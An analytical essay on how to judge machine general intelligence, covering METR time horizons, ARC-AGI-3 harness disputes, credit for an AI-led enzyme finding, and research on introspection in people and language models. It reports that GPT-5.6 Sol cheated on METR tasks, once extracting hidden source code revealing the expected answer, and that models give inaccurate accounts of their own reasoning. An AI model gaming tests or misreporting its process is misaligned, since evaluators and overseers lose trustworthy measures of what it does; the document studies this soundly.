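METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as that time increases. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes almost all one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and few 30-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon measures human working time, not how long the model runs. The model may need only minutes for an eight-hour task.

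In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
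|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule for counting cheating attempts can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if the examiner leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. The estimated horizon could therefore be shorter than these tasks, about as long or longer.

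METR's standard rule is suited to judging whether an employer could rely on the system, since a worker who steals the answers needs supervision. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting the cheating as success rewards skill at finding loopholes, which is a real ability but different from the ability to do the task. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other test scores and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

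A long horizon would be limited evidence for the Charter's claim, because few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments. The tasks are also all in software, where longer work tends to be harder for models. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the Remote Labor Index and gave up, because success on those projects did not decline with length.

### Work the system has not seen before

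In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test". The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including video-call software. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate. Ng objects to questions fixed in advance because developers end up adjusting their models to them, so the judge reveals nothing about the work beforehand. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

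This test would cover much of what GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out, including conversation with other people and learning on the job. Developers would also find it harder to prepare a model for it than for a published set of tasks, because the judge can choose any computer-based work.

Because each judge is free to choose the jobs, systems that face different judges do different work, which makes it hard to compare them or to measure progress from year to year. Ng does not say how many jobs a machine must pass, and a single one would prove little. If a general system can do 95% of the jobs a judge might choose and a less general one can do 60%, a pass on one job favours the hypothesis that the system is the more general one by a ratio of only 0.95 to 0.60, or about 1.6. If each system has to pass five jobs chosen independently, their chances are 77% and 8%, and the ratio rises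 to about 10. Five multi-day trials with human professionals for comparison would be expensive, but much less so than acting on a mistaken claim of AGI.

### Is work the right thing to measure?

Machines can take over work without having general intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues point out that when electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people learned other jobs, for which the calculators were useless. They argue that AI is different, and that a system which automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general abilities that people use to learn new jobs. The condition about overfitting is essential because a developer could train a separate program for each of a thousand occupations. The Charter's plural "systems" seems to allow the whole collection to count, even if none of the programs could learn another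 occupation.

A generally intelligent system might also do little paid work if laws reserve jobs for people, customers prefer human workers, or the system costs too much. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so they measure what models can do instead of how widely firms use them. Measuring capability answers the objection about adoption, but the criterion still demands more than the general intelligence people have. No individual outperforms others at most kinds of paid work, and most of us would fail at nearly every GDPval occupation without years of training. A system that doesn't meet the Charter's definition may therefore still be as general as a person.

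The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines take them over. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines now do most of what they did. Judged by the work of 1800, self-driving tractors and harvesters would come close to meeting the Charter's definition. If we judge by today's work instead, the standard keeps moving, because once a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of that task tends to fall and people turn to work that machines do badly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the rise in Remote Labor Index scores as a contest between expanding AI capability and expanding human comparative advantage. If people kept finding new work fast enough, AI could improve every year without ever outperforming them at most of what the economy values.

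Anyone who applies the criterion therefore has to say which date's list of work they are using. A fixed list gives a definite answer, but developers can train for it. A better test of generality would use jobs that appeared after the system's training ended, and compare how quickly the system and human newcomers learned to do them well.

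## What counts as the system, and whose intelligence it is

A test score describes whatever took the test. With a person, it is almost always clear what that was, but an AI model takes a test through a harness, often with tools, and after much help from people. Anyone who says that an AI system has general intelligence has to say which of these the system includes. A 2026 disagreement about the harness for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, showed how much can depend on the answer.

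### A dispute about memory

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In July 2026 OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and blamed the low score on two features of ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so Sol could no longer see its early moves.

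OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. One kept Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions its users do not meet.

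ARC Prize kept its harness bare to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who write software around it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the competence in the first result evidently came from the harness.

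The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet then ruled out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that the settings and costs are reported. This distinction seems right, since a general memory feature holds no solutions to the games. Allowing such settings does make different companies' results harder to compare. The headline comparison with Claude Opus 5 has another flaw, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the harder semi-private ones.

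By the time GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize had two harnesses. The standard one kept only a model's own notes, while the "Provider Adapter" also kept its hidden reasoning and used compaction. Astra played the semi-private games in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
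| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain of 61.5 points in that row presumably comes mostly from how the adapter keeps the record of the game. ARC Prize did not publish a run that separates the two features. The adapter also cost less at every level of effort, about $17,000 to $23,000 a run against $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard harness.

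The standard harness measures how models compare when each gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to write down, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays when using the memory its maker designed for it. Scores should therefore be compared only within the same setup. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

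ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. But the people who set the human baseline kept their train of thought from move to move, so in that respect the Provider Adapter puts the machine in a position closer to theirs. The standard harness partly measures how well a player takes notes when those notes are all it will remember. This skill is useful, though few people have ever needed it, and Astra seems much better at it than Sol.

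### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for testing whole systems, including their built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate cleanly. Testing the model without its tools would also reveal little about how the system behaves when people use it. The human brain has specialised parts too, and tests of people do not exclude them.

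Burnell and colleagues find it awkward to attribute intelligence to the whole system, because a model would then become more intelligent whenever someone improved its harness. That would be like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Defining general intelligence as competence across many kinds of task partly answers this worry. A calculator helps with arithmetic and hardly anything else, so it adds little to anyone's general competence. But almost every long task needs memory. A person who recovered the ability to remember the past hour would become competent at a great many things, and we would not think it silly to count that. So a harness that supplies lasting memory can reasonably change whether we judge a system to be generally intelligent, while one that supplies a calculator should hardly affect that judgment.

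It also matters who made the tool. In another of ARC Prize's set-ups, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and one that predicted the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of model and tools, because its human testers had no way to run code. That is fair as a comparison with people, but Astra wrote the route-finder itself after encountering the maze, so the program is evidence of Astra's competence in a way that an engineer's route-finder would not be. The Next Web mentions that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Under Chollet's rule, that result counts in Opus 5's favour only if Nvidia's engineers put nothing about the games into the harness.

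### The extended mind

Philosophers argued about where a thinker ends long before harnesses existed. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Their principle is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head.

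"The Extended Mind" counts something a person consults as part of their mind only under certain conditions. In its example, Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily get at its contents, trusts them without checking, and accepted them when he wrote them down. Astra's notes in the standard harness meet roughly the same conditions. A calculator lent for one exam does not, because its user cannot count on having it afterwards.

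The main objection, from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A violinist needs a violin to perform and adjusts to it from moment to moment, but it does not follow that her musical understanding is partly in the violin. Adams and Aizawa want an independent account of what makes a process mental, and they think notebooks would not qualify, because ink marks get their meaning only from people's agreement on how to read them. Clark answers that his case rests on what the notebook does, not on its connection to Otto. Critics reply that the notebook does not do what memory does. For example, it lacks people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best.

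Differences of that kind matter less for a criterion based on competence than they would for a claim that Otto's notebook is a *human* memory, because competence depends only on whether the information is there when the task requires it. Researchers can also report a test without settling where minds end. "Astra, with compaction and its reasoning preserved, scored 99.9%" is true on either view. The philosophical question matters again when someone shortens the sentence to "Astra scored 99.9%" and then treats the intelligence as a property of the model alone.

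### Systems formed from human text

Even if we count only the model as the system, much of what it contains came from people. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents. They compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers. A language model condenses a vast amount of text and lets a user draw on it in new combinations. On this view, asking whether a model is as clever as a person is a mistake, much as it would be to ask that of a market.

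Comparing a model to a very good library explains a lot about how it answers examination questions. When the question is about contract law, lawyers who wrote about contracts did much of the thinking, and the model makes that thinking available.

One reply is that this describes where a system's knowledge came from, not what the system can do with it. People also get their language, arithmetic and most of their facts from others. Someone who grew up without access to anyone else's knowledge would never become a contract lawyer, yet we credit lawyers with their own intelligence. Something can also be both a cultural technology and an intelligent agent, just as a teacher passes on a culture and thinks for herself.

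The reply is strongest for tasks that the training text doesn't describe. A library cannot play a game that none of its books describe, but Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and invented a notation for them. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that the games resemble puzzles people have written about, and models do draw such analogies. But human players draw them too, so the resemblance cannot by itself show that the intelligence belongs to someone else. Their view is a good reason to discount high scores on knowledge tests, but a weaker reason to discount fast learning, and it becomes weaker still as the tasks move further from the training text.

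### Systems built with earlier systems

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merging code means accepting it into the shared programs that a company's engineers work on.

This is Anthropic's own count, and it measures code rather than decisions. An engineer who types a two-line request and gets back 500 lines has written almost none of the program, but may have made the only difficult choice in it. The figure is therefore compatible with people deciding nearly everything that matters about the next model, or rather little of it.

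The share of AI-written code has no direct bearing on whether the next model is intelligent. If human programmers and Claude built identical networks, the two would get the same scores on every test, and nobody would have grounds for calling only one of them general. The share is evidence about the earlier model that wrote the code, but it only shows what Claude can do in a company that supplies the goals and checks the results.

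### The enzyme dispute

When people and a machine produce a result together, the question of whose intelligence it shows becomes a practical one. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". (CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.)

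The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Anthropic's biologists gave the agents five known examples. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents, prompted to find "interesting new examples", worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe the pattern as an array of units about 200 DNA letters long, with a partner gene. They also found that the virus makes large amounts of RNA from the array during infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, or whether it can edit genes.

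Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, he said that he had found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had identified the RNA array more than a year before the announcement. The group had published none of this. But it had regularly used Claude for coding, writing and other tasks for the past three years, and he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He suspected that Anthropic had trained later models on these drafts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them.

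The argument combines three claims that need different evidence, one of which is about who made the discovery first. Mestre is listed as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many in the field knew of these systems. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known and claims credit only for recognising the repeats beside it. If Mestre's account of this repeat array is right, he was also the first to recognise it.

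Being second would not count against Claude's ability, though. A student who proves a theorem without knowing that someone proved it last year has shown as much skill as the first person to prove it. A judgement of Claude's intelligence depends instead on whether it worked independently, and the evidence for that is incomplete. Mestre points out that the systems are rare, that their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, and that Claude turned to the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed. But Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. The transcripts are good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern during the search, but they can't rule out that earlier training had made it more likely to find such a pattern interesting. Mestre grants that "coincidences happen", and NDTV found no established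 evidence that Anthropic used his work.

The system's autonomy is also open to question, because people chose the family of enzymes, supplied the five examples and set up the harness. Anthropic also describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, so some human guidance may have entered before anyone wrote the prompt. "Only high-level direction" may therefore be an accurate description of the 21 hours and still leave out much of the human help.

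### Removing one contributor at a time

An experiment could replace some of this argument. It would give a set of problems to the person alone, to the machine alone, and to both together, and measure how much the score drops when either is removed. The numbers in the next two tables are invented, and they assume that the score is zero with neither contributor.

| Invented case | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Lost without the person | Lost without the machine |
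|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 20 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Skills that need each other | 10 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Overlapping skills | 60 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 5 |

Credit is easy to divide when the person's and the machine's skills are separate. If the person adds 20 points with or without the machine, and the machine adds 50 with or without the person, their joint score is 70.

When the two sets of skills depend on each other, removing the person lowers the joint score of 80 by 60 points and removing the machine lowers it by 70, so the losses add up to 130. The person scores 10 alone and the machine 20, and the other 50 points exist only when both are present. The person may know which problems are promising, for instance, while the machine can search quickly but cannot identify them. The economist Lloyd Shapley's rule averages each contributor's effect over the two orders in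 which they might join, which gives the person (10 + 60)/2 = 35 points and the machine (20 + 70)/2 = 45. Dividing the 80 points in proportion to the solo scores gives about 27 and 53. Both rules fit the measurements perfectly, and repeating the experiment could not favour either one, because the choice between them depends on what one considers fair.

Overlapping skills produce the opposite illusion. Removing either contributor alone lowers the score by only 5 points, so a careless reader of the removal scores would conclude that neither did much.

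Raising Astra's reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, partly because the score there was already close to 100%. How much of Astra's score was due to reasoning therefore depends on the harness.

A finer experiment varies the person's help instead of removing it all, and gives the same help to a much weaker program. Continuing the case in which the machine scores 20 alone and 80 with the person:

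| Help from the person (invented scores) | Machine | Weaker program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Chooses the area to search | 45 | 5 |
| Also supplies examples | 70 | 15 |
| Also corrects every step | 80 | 75 |

Giving the same help to a weaker program is a way to measure how much of the answer the help contains. The weaker program gains little when a person chooses an area and supplies examples, so a machine that scores 70 with that help must be contributing a great deal. When the person corrects every step, the weaker program does almost as well as the machine, so a score of 80 is very little evidence of what the machine can do. The Duke result is similar, except that the testers changed the game so that the human help no longer fitted it.

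We can judge general intelligence without dividing credit for the joint score between the people and the machine. A team that includes a competent person has general intelligence because that person already has it. To count as AGI, the machine must do well on many unfamiliar tasks with no more help than a capable newcomer would get, usually a description of the job and perhaps a few examples. The first two or three rows of the second table are relevant to whether a machine meets this standard, but the last row is not.

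Anthropic could run much of this on its enzyme search by withholding the five examples, then the instruction to look at reverse transcriptases, and by giving the full prompt to a weaker model. Mestre's suspicion is harder to test, because changing a prompt can't remove help that came through training. A version of Claude from before he shared his drafts would also be less capable, so if it failed to find the array, the cause could be either the missing drafts or the weaker model. Discoveries in areas no user had discussed with Claude would be more informative, if biologists could confirm that nobody had been working on them.

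## Why introspection is a weak guide to other minds

Varying the help a machine receives can show how much of a result is its own work, but not how the machine produced it. People tend to infer that from how they would have done it themselves. A biologist who would have needed curiosity and insight to notice an odd repeat in viral DNA may credit the agent that noticed it with the same qualities, and then expect it to do whatever else a curious and insightful person can. Her expectation rests on introspection, which is judging one's own mental states and processes by looking inward.

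### The argument from analogy

In an 1865 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued from his own case that other people have minds. They have bodies like his, which he knew to be a precondition of his own feelings, and they behave in ways that he knew feelings to cause in himself. Bertrand Russell defended the same kind of argument, and in 1948 he added the principle that if an effect has had a certain cause every time we could check, it probably has that cause in most of the cases we cannot check.

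Applied to thinking, the argument runs:

1. I know that thought produces my own sensible answers.
2. This being also gives sensible answers.
3. So thought probably produces its answers too.

When the being is a machine, this version leaves out half of Mill's evidence, because the machine has no body like his. The philosopher Alec Hyslop considers the body the more important half. He warns that similar effects can have different causes, and relies instead on the principle that similar causes have similar effects. If certain brain states produce thoughts in me, similar brain states should produce thoughts in you. A computer chip has no brain states, so Hyslop's version does not apply to it.

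The argument has two weak steps even when the being is human. Premise 1 holds only if I know how my own behaviour arises, and the conclusion generalises from a single case. Critics also object that nobody could check the conclusion. This objection matters less for general intelligence than for feelings, because an examiner who doubts a machine's competence can set it another task. Many philosophers now prefer inference to the best explanation, which does not have to start from one's own mind.

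### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) disputed premise 1, concluding that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was of the best quality, and explained why. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. (*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reproduces percentages from a later paper of 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right, a ratio of a little over three to one.) Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

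People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Both groups rated the emotional impact about the same, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer questions about what influenced them by drawing on general beliefs about what usually causes what. They point out that people who had only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences as its participants reported, so the participants' reports added little to what an outsider could have guessed.

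The stockings experiment has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The effect of position also varies. An earlier study of Californian supermarkets found that shoppers preferred the middle of a shelf, while Nakajima and colleagues found a mild preference for the right in Japanese supermarkets. But the stockings were identical, so no real difference in quality could have decided people's choices.

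*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that position is a cause of the decision process, not part of it, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair in turn and liked the last pair best, without knowing that it seemed best because it came last. This objection is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not rescue the argument from analogy, because Premise 1 is a claim about what causes my behaviour, which is what the shopper got wrong.

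### Choice blindness

The stocking experiment reveals the error only in the group, because some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway and nobody can say which ones its position swayed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect the error in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

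In a study of what Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness, participants picked one of two faces and explained their choice, but in some trials they were shown the face they had rejected as if they had picked it. They noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 such trials (13%), or in no more than 26% counting those who mentioned it afterwards. Detection was no better when the two faces looked very different. In most of these trials people explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as the ones for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, so their explanations sometimes included part of the real reason.

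Other experiments have found higher detection rates. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants noticed only 17% of swaps at the time, but 75% of participants had mentioned such a problem by the end.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that people often notice a swap and keep quiet. They ran the task on a computer with eight swaps per person and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked which trials had included a swap. With colour photographs, 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and identified 84% afterwards. Their pupils widened even on swaps they had not reported. Some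 said they had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original test, 23 participants identified only 43% of the swaps afterwards, so they may have missed many of them. Even so, the 13% reported in 2005 probably understates how often people notice. In the first experiment, ten people never reported a swap, but eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. People can apparently produce a plausible reason for a choice they know they did not make, so a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of the thinking behind an action.

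### Errors about current experience

People may be wrong about what is going through their minds now, as well as about why they act. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people make gross errors about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect carefully.

Introspection can mislead people about their own vision. Many people believe that they see most of the scene in front of them clearly, but someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side usually cannot identify it until it is almost in front of her. Careful people also disagree about whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond inner pictures and feelings. Some of them may be mistaken, or their minds may really differ, in which case one person's introspection is a poor guide even to other people.

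Schwitzgebel's argument is about experience, not competence, but it affects what we may demand of a machine. If we cannot tell whether our own thinking needs mental pictures, we cannot conclude that a machine without them lacks something thinking requires. Schwitzgebel still holds that a full science of the mind needs introspection, according to a review of his later book, *Perplexities of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

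### Thinking aloud

The best-known defence of people's reports of their own thinking is "Verbal Reports as Data", a 1980 paper by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. It argues that people can reliably report what they are attending to if they do so while it is still in short-term memory, the small amount of information a person holds in mind at one moment. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 might say, "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, so 408." Talking this way may slow her down but should hardly change the steps. A psychologist can check the report against her errors and the time she takes.

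On their account, people's reports become unreliable when they are asked about something they never attended to, asked too late, or asked for reasons. They then infer an answer. Asking shoppers why they preferred one pair of stockings is an example. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their studies do not rule out accurate reports, for example from people interrupted in the middle of a thought, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

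A weaker form of Premise 1 still holds. I can know many of the steps I took, but not how each one occurred to me. In an example Nisbett and Wilson take from the psychologist George Miller, a person can give her mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how she found it, she can only say that it came to her. Similarly, a mathematician can list the approaches she tried, but usually cannot say why a promising one occurred to her before a hopeless one. Her report leaves out that selection, which may be a large part of what makes her competent at unfamiliar problems.

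### A single case and the space of possible minds

Even if I knew my own mind perfectly, I would know only one mind. The philosopher A. J. Ayer replied to this objection that each of us has observed thought and behaviour together many times. But all those observations come from the same person. I would learn very little about other people's heights by measuring my own a thousand times.

Benham gives a better reply in *Analogies and Other Minds*, arguing that an analogy can support a conclusion from a single instance. A zoologist who dissects one beetle of a new species can say where the heart is in the others, because she already knows that members of a species share their anatomy. We have similar knowledge about people, whose brains develop according to the same plan. We know of no such plan shared by people and language models, so the reply supports the argument only for other humans.

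In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman wrote that he expected this space to have many divisions, with designs differing in the abilities they combine. For instance, one system might plan well but be unable to change its goals, while another might learn quickly but be unable to monitor its own reasoning. He rejected the idea of a single line between things with minds and things without, as well as that of a smooth scale from one to the other. Through introspection, each of us can learn, imperfectly, about only one mind in this space. Sloman proposed mapping the space by studying what different systems can do and which mechanisms make it possible.

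Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" argues that imagination tells us little about minds very different from our own. Bats find their way by sonar. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but this tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat. Imagination draws on experience, and no human experience includes sonar.

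Nagel is writing about consciousness rather than general intelligence, but he also notes that bats use echoes to distinguish distance, size, shape and movement about as precisely as we do by sight. Scientists established this by experiment, without knowing what sonar feels like. Examiners can likewise find out what a machine can do without being able to imagine its inner life, if it has one.

### Moravec's paradox

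Introspection also misleads us about which tasks are difficult. Moravec's paradox is the observation, from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move.

His explanation was that our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get better at seeing and moving, so we now do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, so we do it slowly and with effort. How hard a task feels therefore reflects how well evolution prepared us for it, and may have little to do with how much computation it takes.

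The paradox does not mean that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Tasks can fall into any of four groups:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for computers** | Telling which of two numbers is larger | Multiplying two ten-digit numbers |
| **Hard for computers** | Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen | Forecasting the weather on a given day next year |

Moravec's examples come from only two of these groups, bottom left and top right. The other two get little attention because nobody finds them surprising. Tasks also move between groups as technology improves. In 1988 fluent conversation was in the same group as tidying the kitchen, but language models have since made it easy for computers.

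How difficult a task feels to us thus doesn't reliably predict, in either direction, how difficult it is for a model. Most people still rely on that feeling, which helps explain why they expect a model that wins an olympiad medal to manage ordinary reasoning too.

### Why a machine's own account is weak evidence

Unlike a bat, which cannot describe its sonar, a language model can talk about how it works. But what it says may be unreliable, because it learned to talk from human writing, in which people constantly describe their own thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that this gives models a "playbook" for acting as if they could introspect, whether or not they can.

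Suppose someone asks a model how it solved a riddle, and it replies that it was stuck for a while and then suddenly saw the answer. People often write this about riddles, so the model might well produce it whether or not anything similar happened in its network. Because the report would be about equally probable either way, it would be very weak evidence that something similar did happen. Removing such descriptions from the training text would be hard, because they appear throughout novels, letters and everyday conversation.

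A further problem is that developers use later training to teach a model how to talk about itself. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a "transformer-based language model". Because of its training, the model can say this without examining itself.

Models can also give plausible accounts of their own reasoning that do not match the process, much like Nisbett and Wilson's participants who explained their choice of stockings. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

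### Planting a concept and asking about it

To find out whether a model's report reflects its internal state, researchers need to know that state independently of the report. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this by creating the state himself, in experiments the company announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about dust, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a different prompt. This prompt said that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A response counted as a success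 only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported a thought before mentioning the word. The order mattered because a model that had already written "dust" could have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so a correct report multiplied the odds of an injection by at least six or seven. A denial was much weaker evidence, because the model missed most injections. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

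Lindsey checked several less interesting explanations:

- An injection might make the model say yes to everything. He therefore made the same injections while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers.
- The model might claim a detection just to have an excuse for mentioning the word. When the prompt also invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
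- The prompt might prepare the model to look for injections, and this does seem to matter. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model was evidently using some record of its earlier state as well as the text. But the record was false, and the model accepted it as readily as many of Johansson's participants accepted the wrong face.

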